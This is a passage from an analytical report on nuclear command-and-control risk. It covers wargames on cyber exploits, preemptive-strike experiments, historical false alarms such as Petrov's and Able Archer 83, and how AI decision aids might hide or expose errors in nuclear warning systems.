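In the first scenario, having a vulnerability seemed to make teams more careful with their own exploit. In the second, nearly all the teams with both secrets used their exploit. One reasoned that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, so it would attack Other State's NC3 to gain time. This team was striking first out of fear, though with a cyberattack instead of a nuclear weapon. The surveys suggest that many players saw hacking as a less escalatory option, partly because it was covert.

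The exploit was often only part of the attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to do it by hacking its NC3, and nineteen planned to combine hacking with other methods, such as air strikes. Only four planned such a campaign without hacking, and the researchers had not given any of those four an exploit. One team planned to hack Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force it to surrender.

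Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit caused the riskiest behaviour. They note that the two handouts used nearly the same words, yet players trusted the exploit and tended to play down the vulnerability. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the weakness even though the handout said it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included an attack on Other State's NC3 in their second plan, although they had no information about whether it could succeed.

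The last group does look overconfident, although the form listed "Cyber attack on nuclear C3" as an action, which may have suggested the idea. The case is weaker for teams that had the exploit, because they were mostly believing a handout that described it as probably effective. The exploit also gave them both a new ability and more confidence, and the two effects cannot be separated in this game. A better test of overconfidence would give every team the same exploit and vary the reliability stated in the handout.

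### How far the game resembles a real crisis

The researchers made the cyber weapon much stronger than most real ones so that, if it had no effect, they could conclude that weaker ones would not matter either. They think such a tool is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. The results therefore show what people might do with an extraordinary advantage, but are weak evidence of how often a government would have one.

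The vulnerable teams also knew about their weakness, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a target that does not know and stands firm when it should not. The game gives some support to their account of the attacker, which becomes bolder when it holds a secret advantage. It cannot test their account of the target, or show how a government would react on discovering that a rival had broken into its NC3, because nobody played Other State and the teams never learned what happened after they submitted their plans.

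Most of the players had never run a country, although those who played online included a former head of state. Players also decided in groups, which sometimes stopped an aggressive member. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". An American president does not need anyone's agreement to order a launch, so the game may underestimate the danger from a single reckless leader.

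The two countries in the game were also equally strong. A small nuclear state facing the United States might be much more afraid of losing its weapons, and the game provides little evidence of what such a state would do.

Even so, wargames have some advantages over asking people what they would do. When the researchers compared an online version of the game with a survey about the same crisis, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of survey respondents. An article in War on the Rocks also points out that, to some extent, the alternative to wargame data is no data at all.

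### Fear and doubt in the laboratory

Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem using simpler games played for real money. The stakes are tiny, but the players face real opponents and the researchers can change one thing at a time.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a game in which two players earn money over many rounds. Either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all past earnings, earns much less in future and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains no money, so players who cared only about money and trusted each other to be sensible would never attack. Yet fear of the other player led up to 80 percent of them to strike. Abbink and de Haan found no sign that people attacked out of pure nastiness, but many feared that their opponent would. Some pairs built trust.

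*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) similarly reports that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant share of participants to strike first, even though neither side had an incentive to attack. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), an experiment with 176 participants, also found that fear, but not spite, led people to attack.

These results seem to contradict the restraint in the wargame. One likely reason is that a mistaken attack had much worse consequences in the wargame. In the laboratory, a player who attacks without good reason loses a little money but permanently removes the threat. In the wargame, players imagined starting a nuclear war against a country that might well retaliate, and many said they wanted to avoid nuclear use in almost any circumstances.

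A later experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019), tested whether doubt about the result of an attack can hold people back. Pairs of players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars in each of twelve rounds. They could spend a dollar a round on a "rocket" and $1.50 on a strike. A player with more rockets than the opponent could strike safely. If both had the same number, a strike ruined them both. If a player with fewer rockets struck, only that player was ruined. Players could see each other's rockets in one version of the game but not in another.

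Players struck much less often when they could not see the other side's rockets, probably because a player who could see a lead knew an attack would succeed, while one who could not see the opponent's rockets had to risk ruin to attack. Hiding the rockets did not significantly reduce spending on them. Strikes became much more common when the researchers gave one player a head start of half a rocket, because the two sides could then never be equal.

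This is the clearest experimental support for hiding the size of an arsenal. But in the game, a lead of one rocket guaranteed a successful strike, which no real attacker could count on. The game also had no false alarms. Its players had no dispute to settle, so it could not show whether secrecy causes wars by preventing a deal.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used a bargaining game to test Fearon's explanations for war more directly. Quek compared private information with the commitment problem, which arises when a side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength later. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting between the players, private information made no significant difference. Secrets could still matter, since the experiment may have missed a small effect and the result applies only to shifting power.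 But it suggests that telling the truth may not be enough to prevent conflict when one side expects its position to get worse.

A hacked command system can create a commitment problem, because the target cannot promise to leave the damage unrepaired. The experiment in Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022) suggests that war is less likely when the coming shift in power is smaller, or when the rising side can commit itself not to exploit it.

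### Command systems that tempt an attacker

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that an attacker's confidence depends on the shape of the network. If all the warning data passes through a few large centres, or all the orders go out through a few command posts, an attacker may believe disabling those would disable everything. The attacker cannot be sure how much damage an attack will do if the same work is spread over many small centres with many links between them.

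Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting any one of the links that carry orders, and the links do not share a weakness. The chance of cutting them all is 59 percent with five links (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 35 percent with ten. These odds would be the same even if the attacker had a complete map of the system, so a government that adds independent links has less need to keep the layout secret.

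Extra command posts and links cost money, and the always/never dilemma applies here too. Schneider thinks governments accept a few fragile command posts partly to prevent unauthorised orders. She suggests that a state could keep only a few command posts but give them several different ways to communicate.

The usual remedy for entanglement, keeping nuclear and conventional networks apart, makes an enemy less likely to hit the nuclear network by accident. But Schneider's argument implies that it also shows an enemy who wants to disable the nuclear forces which network to attack. She therefore expects the temptation to attack deliberately to be greatest when a nuclear network is separate and has only a few large centres. When large centres serve both kinds of forces, she expects inadvertent escalation to be the main danger. A dense network of small shared centres is harder to destroy, but she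 thinks its complexity makes accidents more likely.

These are hypotheses that nobody has tested, and Schneider's emphasis has varied. The article says that inadvertent or accidental nuclear use may be more likely and more dangerous than a deliberate strike. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview about the article, she said she began her research convinced that uncertainty would be the main path to war. Her wargames changed her mind, because uncertainty about hacking mostly made players confused, anxious and slow. She increasingly thinks the greater danger comes from networks that make an attacker certain it has found a weakness.

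Schneider also described how certainty can mislead a defender. As a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When something seemed to be moving south, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that time of day and that they tended to fail in a particular way, so she could ignore that part of the screen and still trust the rest. A modern display combines so many sources that she thinks she would now have to believe all or none of it.

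This is an anecdote, but it describes a difficulty the wargame left out. The players had a short handout telling them what was wrong with their command system, whereas a real officer might have to work out whether anything was wrong at all, using equipment that might itself be faulty.

### What the experiments leave of each position

The wargame supports part of the view that secrecy between rivals causes miscalculation, namely its claim about the attacker. Only teams with a secret way into the rival's NC3 used nuclear weapons, and most plans to disarm the rival involved hacking. The claim that the other side would then be too confident is still theoretical. The wargame results mostly went against the prediction that a government would launch because it feared for its command system, though the prediction may hold for weaker states or more frightened leaders. The laboratory games show that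 fear alone can make people attack when they think they have little to lose by attacking.

People who think the danger lies inside the state can cite the teams that delegated or automated the decision to launch. While trying to solve one problem with their command system, these players created another within about three hours. People who hold this view also make the larger claim that real systems are too complicated for those who run them. The players had no real machinery to misunderstand, so that claim needs evidence from real systems.

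Defenders of secrecy are right that doubt about whether an attack would succeed can restrain an attacker, and the hidden rockets are the best evidence for this. But doubt about whether the other side is going to attack led many people in the laboratory to strike first, and hiding a missile's location may create both kinds of doubt at once. The defenders' argument also doesn't justify every military secret, because the secret exploit in the wargame removed the attacker's doubt.

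## What past false alarms and war scares show

Officers have sometimes had only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and leaders have come close to ordering attacks without knowing what weapons they faced. Governments, veterans and historians have released enough information about seven episodes between 1962 and 2022 to show who misunderstood what, but it is often much less clear how close each came to disaster.

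### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while the armed forces prepared to invade. According to Soviet documents translated by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, the Soviet troops on the island also had 98 smaller nuclear warheads to fight off an invasion. There were 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs. American intelligence detected none of them.

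On 25 October 1962, American photo analysts spotted Luna launchers in Cuba, which could fire nuclear or conventional warheads, but planners discounted the possibility that they were nuclear-armed. Analysts also mistook Soviet cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences, so the Americans did not realise that an invasion could bring a nuclear attack on their naval base at Guantanamo.

In 1962, Soviet commanders in Cuba could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. They were physically able to fire the smaller nuclear weapons, but historians disagree about whether they had permission. In September the defence ministry drafted an order permitting them to do so if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow, but the minister never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the commanders had received the same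 authority orally. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Moscow forbade them to use the weapons without its order.

The Archive treats this ban as indirect evidence that the commanders had expected to use the weapons, and concludes that they would very probably have fired them if American troops had landed. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the ban also shows that Moscow could still reach its commanders and wanted to restrain them, although an invasion might have cut off communication.

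By concealing its tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, the Soviet Union made an American invasion look less dangerous than it was. Because Kennedy did not know about the warheads, they could not deter him and played no part in his decision to hold off the invasion. The immediate danger passed on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was shocked to learn about the tactical warheads thirty years later.

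Those warheads stayed in Cuba until 1 December. Soviet leaders had planned to train Cuban troops to take over the remaining weapons, and Fidel Castro begged to keep the warheads, pointing out that the Americans did not know about them. But the Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, had decided that Moscow could not control its ally. He proposed telling the Cubans that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer.

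### Submarine B-59

The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy hunted them and forced some to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) notes that the navy did not know that one of the submarines it forced to surface had a nuclear torpedo.

On the night of 27 October, B-59 surfaced because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead. According to accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky thought that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff,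 was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

The evidence for the torpedo order is second-hand. Arkhipov was the only person on the tower who later spoke publicly about what happened there. In 1997 he described the confusion of the captain, Savitsky, but said only that a captain in that position *could* have dived and used his weapons. He used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. The officers who say that Savitsky called for the torpedo were not on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine.

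If their account is right, the Americans did not know that they were harassing a nuclear-armed crew, and the captain could not tell a signal from an attack. Washington had issued a notice explaining how its ships would signal submarines to surface, but it is unclear whether B-59 received it. The Soviet navy also missed a chance to learn from the episode, because the submarine commanders left it out of their report to Moscow.

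### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD calls a threat assessment conference of senior officers when its commander thinks an attack is possible. It called five between October 1979 and June 1980, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. An old rocket body falling out of orbit prompted one, and a Soviet training missile whose early path seemed to lead to the United States prompted a second. The remaining three originated in NORAD's own computers.

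On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed test data into the live system, and screens showed a mass attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes, though fighter aircraft had already taken off.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing the zeros with other digits, so command posts received reports of a large attack. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers found nothing on the sensors, and the numbers on the screens changed in ways that made no sense. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later, while NORAD was running tests.

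NORAD's officers could not see what their own computers were sending to everyone else. To fix this, NORAD added a screen that showed them this outgoing data. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and spent $16 million on a separate centre for testing software.

The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and at one stage eight contractors and four air force contract offices shared the work of developing it. But the auditors blamed the false alarms on poor procedures and missing software checks, and judged all three computer failures preventable. Their findings fit the engineers' criticism of normal accident theory better than they fit the theory.

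In 1985 testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that the faulty chip cost 46 cents. None of the five alarms led to the next stage, a conference that includes the president. The officers also had many sources to check an alarm against. A U.S. Senate report on the system lists four command posts and several separate radars.

### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

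On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later recalled that it showed one launch and then four more. He decided the alarm was false because he did not fully trust the new system, expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

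Petrov could see the computer's conclusion but not the reason for it. More openness from Washington would hardly have helped, since Soviet equipment had produced the false picture of American missile silos.

The historian Simon Miles (2020) writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff knew about the alarm and immediately accepted Petrov's judgement that it was false. In popular versions, such as The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once but twice in 1983*, Petrov saved the world by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Miles thinks officers who expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov's judgement. The General Staff's acceptance is reasonable evidence that they were not eager to launch, but weaker evidence of what they would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

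*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), estimates that Soviet leaders would have had at most ten minutes to respond to a surprise attack. When time was extremely short, the general secretary could order a launch alone. Yuri Andropov, who held the post, suffered kidney failure that same month, so a very sick man might have had to make the decision by himself.

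Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but he relied partly on the assumption that an American attack would begin with many missiles. An attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with only a few.

### RYaN and Able Archer 83

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its name, RYaN, came from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught their country unprepared, and feared that the United States was gaining a decisive military lead.

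The programme gave officers abroad a list of warning signs to watch for, including full car parks at government buildings, blood donation drives, museums moving their treasures to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. It also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. PFIAB reports that the model used 40,000 weighted items of data and gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The board found it unclear how much this influenced the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Soviet Communist Party.

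A low score measured Soviet weakness, not whether anyone planned to attack. Moscow also wanted a report from abroad every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. KGB officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they sent alarming material to satisfy headquarters. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that their own office might be partly responsible. Leaders in Moscow could easily mistake reports prompted by their own fears for independent confirmation of them.

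From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise simulated a move through each stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. The board found that Soviet forces responded on a scale it had not seen for earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended most other flights, moved nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter and put some aircraft on 30-minute readiness.

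In 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of Soviet military moves and decided not to raise the American alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) says his decision may have ended the danger. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told the officers in charge what the Soviet moves might mean. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not perceived a real danger of war. The board thought this conclusion was far too confident, and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

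### The case that Able Archer was not a near-war

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise might hide an attack and never considered striking first. He points out that most accounts of a near-war go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky described an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives.

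East German and Czechoslovak files suggest that the Warsaw Pact understood the exercise well. An East German military report described much of the script in advance and noted that the simulated nuclear war did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

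Miles also looks at what Soviet leaders did. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner in September. At its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his bodyguards recalled no urgent visits from advisers during the exercise. Several senior officials later said they had never heard of any alarm about the exercise.

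RYaN was unfinished. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not been made, and the final list of 292 warning signs dates from 1986. But PFIAB says the computer model had been running since 1979. Miles's documents date from the time, so they are better evidence about the computer. Even without a finished computer, alarming reports could have reached Moscow, because the KGB began sending instructions to its offices abroad in February 1983.

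Miles says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the simulated nuclear war began. That timing would make little sense if commanders feared that this part of the exercise concealed an attack. PFIAB says that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, which is compatible with Miles's date, but it also says that most flights remained suspended until the 10th.

Miles has better evidence about the leaders, although the KGB's archives remain closed and retired officials may prefer to remember themselves as calm. PFIAB has better evidence about some military units because it could use American intelligence that is still secret. The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. PFIAB admits that the depth of Soviet concern is "difficult to gauge", and Miles accepts that some units raised their alert and that leaders worried about accidental war.

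The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the agency historian Benjamin Fischer, concludes that the Soviet war scare "was for real". Miles notes that it relies on Gordievsky's published account for the Soviet reaction to the Able Archer exercise. A real Soviet fear of American intentions in the early 1980s would not by itself mean that Able Archer nearly caused a war. The KGB and East German files in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* illustrate this distinction, since most of them concern RYaN and do not mention the exercise.

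### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets usually launched there, and it looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but officials had not passed the notice on to the crews.

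The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president with the military leadership and lets him authorise a launch. The crews kept tracking the rocket and within minutes determined that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, as planned.

The episode became famous in large part because of Yeltsin's remark, and he had reason to want to look in command, since the war in Chechnya was going badly. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and a single missile would have been an odd way to start a nuclear war. Still, the fear had some basis, because one warhead exploding at high altitude could disable radars and communications before a larger attack.

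The radar crews lacked the information because a large bureaucracy had failed to deliver a letter, not because Norway had concealed anything. That failure is closer to inscrutability than to concealment. Advance notices can prevent false alarms only if they reach the people watching the radar screens.

### India's missile in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian supersonic missile landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from 6.43 p.m. until it came down at 6.50. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died.

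Pakistan announced the incident the following evening. India did not explain it until 11 March, when the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not told it immediately, whether the missile had a self-destruct device, and whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling it. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers and said they had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures.

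The launch was a loss of control, since no political leader had ordered it. Pakistan had no official explanation for two days. India had the most important information and a military hotline to share it, but apparently did not use the hotline. India's first explanation was misleading because it suggested faulty equipment, while the air force later blamed its own people.

The incident stayed small because the missile was unarmed, nobody was hurt and Pakistan chose to wait. It also happened at a calmer time than February 2019, when the two countries' air forces were fighting over Kashmir and a missile from India would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident.

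### How much near misses can tell us

We can infer very little about how dangerous each episode was from the fact that all seven ended peacefully. If each episode independently had a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, all seven would still end peacefully 48 percent of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Even at 35 percent, they would all end peacefully about one time in twenty. We would also expect seven peaceful endings if the chance were one in a million.

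The list is not a fair sample either. If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the others. Some dangerous episodes may still be secret, or nobody may have noticed them at the time. Miles points out that so few cases are known that reinterpreting one can change the overall conclusion. But historians remember dramatic alarms and forget the routine ones that an officer dismissed in a minute, which makes the typical false alarm seem more dangerous than it is.

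The list of NORAD's threat conferences is a better sample, because the auditors included every alarm that reached a certain level, even the unremarkable ones. Five conferences in eight months is about one every seven weeks. That is probably higher than the long-term rate, because Congress asked for the investigation after an unusually bad period.

Estimating what would have happened otherwise is even harder. Suppose Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, and there was a 50 percent chance that headquarters would have believed him, a 20 percent chance that the military would then have advised launching before the radars could confirm the attack, and a 20 percent chance that Andropov would have agreed. Multiplying these gives a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. Halving all three guesses reduces it to 0.25 percent, and doubling them raises it to 16 percent. Nobody knows enough about the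 Soviet leadership to say which set of guesses is best.

Popular retellings tend to hide this uncertainty. Reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) lists other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, including Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations. Historians at the Cold War International History Project (CWIHP, 2024) complain that the supposed lessons of the Cuban crisis rarely include humility and chance.

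A more useful question is whether what averted the danger would work again. NORAD's officers were following a procedure when they compared the warning with other sensors, and the next crew could do the same. The Russian radar crews in 1995 also had time to watch where the rocket went. But the stairway on B-59 was blocked by chance, and Perroots acted on instinct. The NORAD alarms are therefore some evidence that the safeguards worked, while the outcome on B-59, if the second-hand accounts are right, depended much more on luck.

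In nearly every false alarm, having time to check the warning against other sensors was important. But that time would have been of little use if the other sensors had shared the same fault, as in the earlier two-sensor calculation.

Governments still have to act when historians cannot agree. PFIAB suggests judging each explanation of a rival's behaviour by how likely it is and how harmful it would be to reject it wrongly. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda. But ignoring a real fear would have been far more dangerous than taking propaganda too seriously, so running exercises more carefully made sense even if Miles is right about Able Archer.

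### Would more openness have helped?

| Episode | More openness between rivals | Better understanding inside one system |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads in Cuba | Probably, by showing that an invasion could turn nuclear | Somewhat, through clear written orders |
| Submarine B-59 | Probably, if the crew had known the American signals | Yes, through better contact with Moscow |
| NORAD alarms | No | Yes |
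| Petrov's alarm | Hardly | Yes |
| Able Archer 83 | Disputed | Yes, on both sides |
| Norwegian rocket | Norway had already given notice | Yes |
| Indian missile | Yes, through an immediate call | Yes, through safer maintenance |

In the NORAD and Petrov alarms, the other side could have truthfully denied attacking. But a real attacker would also have denied it, so officers needed evidence they could check themselves. The alarms also worried the other side. After newspapers reported the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

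Cuba is the strongest case for disclosure, although if Khrushchev had announced that the smaller warheads were there, American commanders might have pressed for air strikes to destroy them before anyone could use them. The Americans never found the bunkers where the warheads were stored, so announcing that they existed while hiding their location would probably have discouraged an invasion without making the warheads much easier to destroy.

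Able Archer is harder to classify because the openness that mattered most was involuntary. If Miles is right, the Warsaw Pact stayed calm partly because it had a spy inside NATO and could listen to NATO's communications. The United States also left Reagan and other senior leaders out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. According to PFIAB, these signals did not fully reassure some Soviet commanders, and better American intelligence about their fears would have helped as much as more information from NATO. American analysts did not connect the Soviet reaction with American military activities, partly because they knew little about those activities.

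Better understanding inside one system would have helped in every case in the table, but this does not prove that inscrutability is the greater danger. A state's own auditors can find a faulty chip within a year or so. American officials took thirty years to learn about the warheads in Cuba, and they did so only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and its veterans were willing to talk.

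## Does AI make command systems harder or easier to understand?

Whether AI makes a command system harder or easier to understand depends a good deal on the job it does. Engineers traced two of NORAD's false alarms in June 1980 to one faulty chip. If a machine-learning program had caused them, there might have been no single part to find and replace. But a program monitoring the equipment for faults might have detected that the counts of incoming missiles made no sense, and alerted officers before bomber crews started their engines.

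### What AI does in nuclear command today

Nuclear command systems used automation long before machine learning. In the 1950s the United States built a network of large computers to process radar data on Soviet bombers, and by the 1970s its warning satellites identified missile plumes automatically. Hays thinks modern AI differs so much from these systems in speed and scope that its safest role is far harder to judge.

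The public evidence is mostly American. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) and Hays's study describe a mixture of working tools and plans:

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of missile launches | In use |
| AI that analyses intelligence and identifies possible targets in conventional wars | In use |
| Machine-learning software to remove false missile tracks | In development for the US Space Force in 2024 |
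| AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to spot missile threats | Plans announced by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in September 2026 |
| AI at the points where officials decide on nuclear use | No explicit US decision to add it, as of January 2026 |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) claims more broadly that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision-making across the organisations that run nuclear forces. It names no particular system, so outsiders can't tell how much of this AI is nuclear software and how much is conventional software that nuclear planners also use.

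In March 2025, STRATCOM head General Anthony Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Most other nuclear states have made some pledge of human control. These promises still allow extensive use of AI, because a human can approve a decision that software has largely shaped.

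### How ordinary military software can shape a nuclear choice

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides the work of AI decision aids into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. All three can affect a nuclear decision even if the software is not connected to a nuclear system.

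In a conventional war, one program might draw the map that commanders see and leave out reports it rates as unreliable. Another might predict that the enemy will attack within two days, and a third might recommend first destroying a radar that is also part of the enemy's nuclear warning system. If the enemy then puts its missiles on alert, the president has to decide whether it is about to launch them. Humans would have approved every step, but they may never have seen the reports that the first program left out.

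SIPRI's main worry is that AI will weaken the conditions people need to use their judgement. It is less worried that AI will replace people. It expects software to do well at tasks governed by physical laws, such as calculating where a missile will land, and worse at inferring what a rival government intends. During a crisis, leaders may need to understand a rival's intentions much more than they need physical calculations. The danger is greatest for states ready to launch on warning, because they have so little time to question what they are told.

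Hays adds that AI could cause a loss of control if software that reroutes messages around damaged links accidentally bypasses an important decision-maker. Authority would then move to somebody else without anyone deciding this. Hays gives the same medium risk rating to software that sorts information for command centres, which changes what leaders see.

A conventional war has already shown how hard it can be to reconstruct a targeting decision. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, but this doesn't establish that an AI system picked the school.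 To find out, investigators would need to know what data the software received, what it recommended and what people checked before they fired.

### How AI could hide errors

A human analyst who reports an attack can answer an officer's questions, such as which sensor detected the missiles first or what else could have produced the same signal. A neural network may give only a conclusion and a confidence score, and the score is least trustworthy when an event looks unlike anything in the training data. Engineers cannot prove in advance that a network will handle every such event correctly.

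SIPRI warns that when AI systems communicate in ordinary language, the ease of talking to them can lead people to overestimate what the systems can do. Such systems may seem to solve the problem of opacity because an officer can ask them for reasons. The wording and layout of an answer may also influence a leader, even when the software recommends nothing.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. An officer who understands how a program works may still have too little time, or too much data, to check its answer. AI could also make nuclear systems more dangerous without being used in them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how, if AI speeds up conventional war, governments may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and respond by adopting launch on warning or predelegation.

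Enemies can also cause errors on purpose, by corrupting the data a program learns from or feeding false signals to its sensors. Hays also worries about rival states' programs reacting to one another. One side's software might classify the other side's precaution as a threat and recommend a precaution in response, which the other side's software then classifies as a threat. Each government could test its own program thoroughly and still not know how the two would interact.

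### How AI could expose errors

The more hopeful view is that AI could offset weaknesses in the present system. Tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes, and Horowitz thinks that relying on them less could improve performance. Analysts may also struggle to keep up with the growing amount of data from satellites and radars.

Some of the proposed tools are modest. The Space Force software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Another program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. A third could check a sensor's readings for odd patterns that suggest the sensor is failing. This last tool would make a command system easier to understand by showing operators when their own equipment may be failing.

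In the earlier example of two sensors with a shared fault, only 98 of 1,099 double alarms were real, or about 9 percent. Suppose an AI checker caught 90 percent of the false double alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 percent of the real ones. About 97 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. An alarm that passed the check would then have roughly an even chance of being real, up from 9 percent, but the checker would have dismissed about one real attack.

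But suppose all the data reaches the officers through the AI, and the AI falsely reports an attack on one day in 100,000. A single AI error can then set off both alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real is back to about 9 percent. Much therefore depends on whether officers can still see the original sensor readings. An AI checker used alongside the old displays gives them another opinion, but if the AI replaces those displays, they may have no other source to check it against.

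AI might also save time. Horowitz suggests that recognising a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think carefully and could make a hasty response to a false warning less likely. On Blair's timeline, the president's briefing begins before the radars can confirm an attack. AI could shorten the analysis, but the radars still could not detect a missile below the horizon. The saved minutes would help only if the president used them to wait for the radar, not if the armed forces used them to prepare an earlier launch.

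Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would carelessly hand over early warning to a machine, because they test important systems strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. This is a good reason to think full automation is unlikely. It is less reassuring about advisory software, which officers can adopt without feeling that they have given up control.

### What people do with a machine's advice

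Automation bias matters here because the usual safeguard against a bad program is a person who can overrule it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that safeguard in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that told them when something needed a response. The others had to watch the instruments without an aid.

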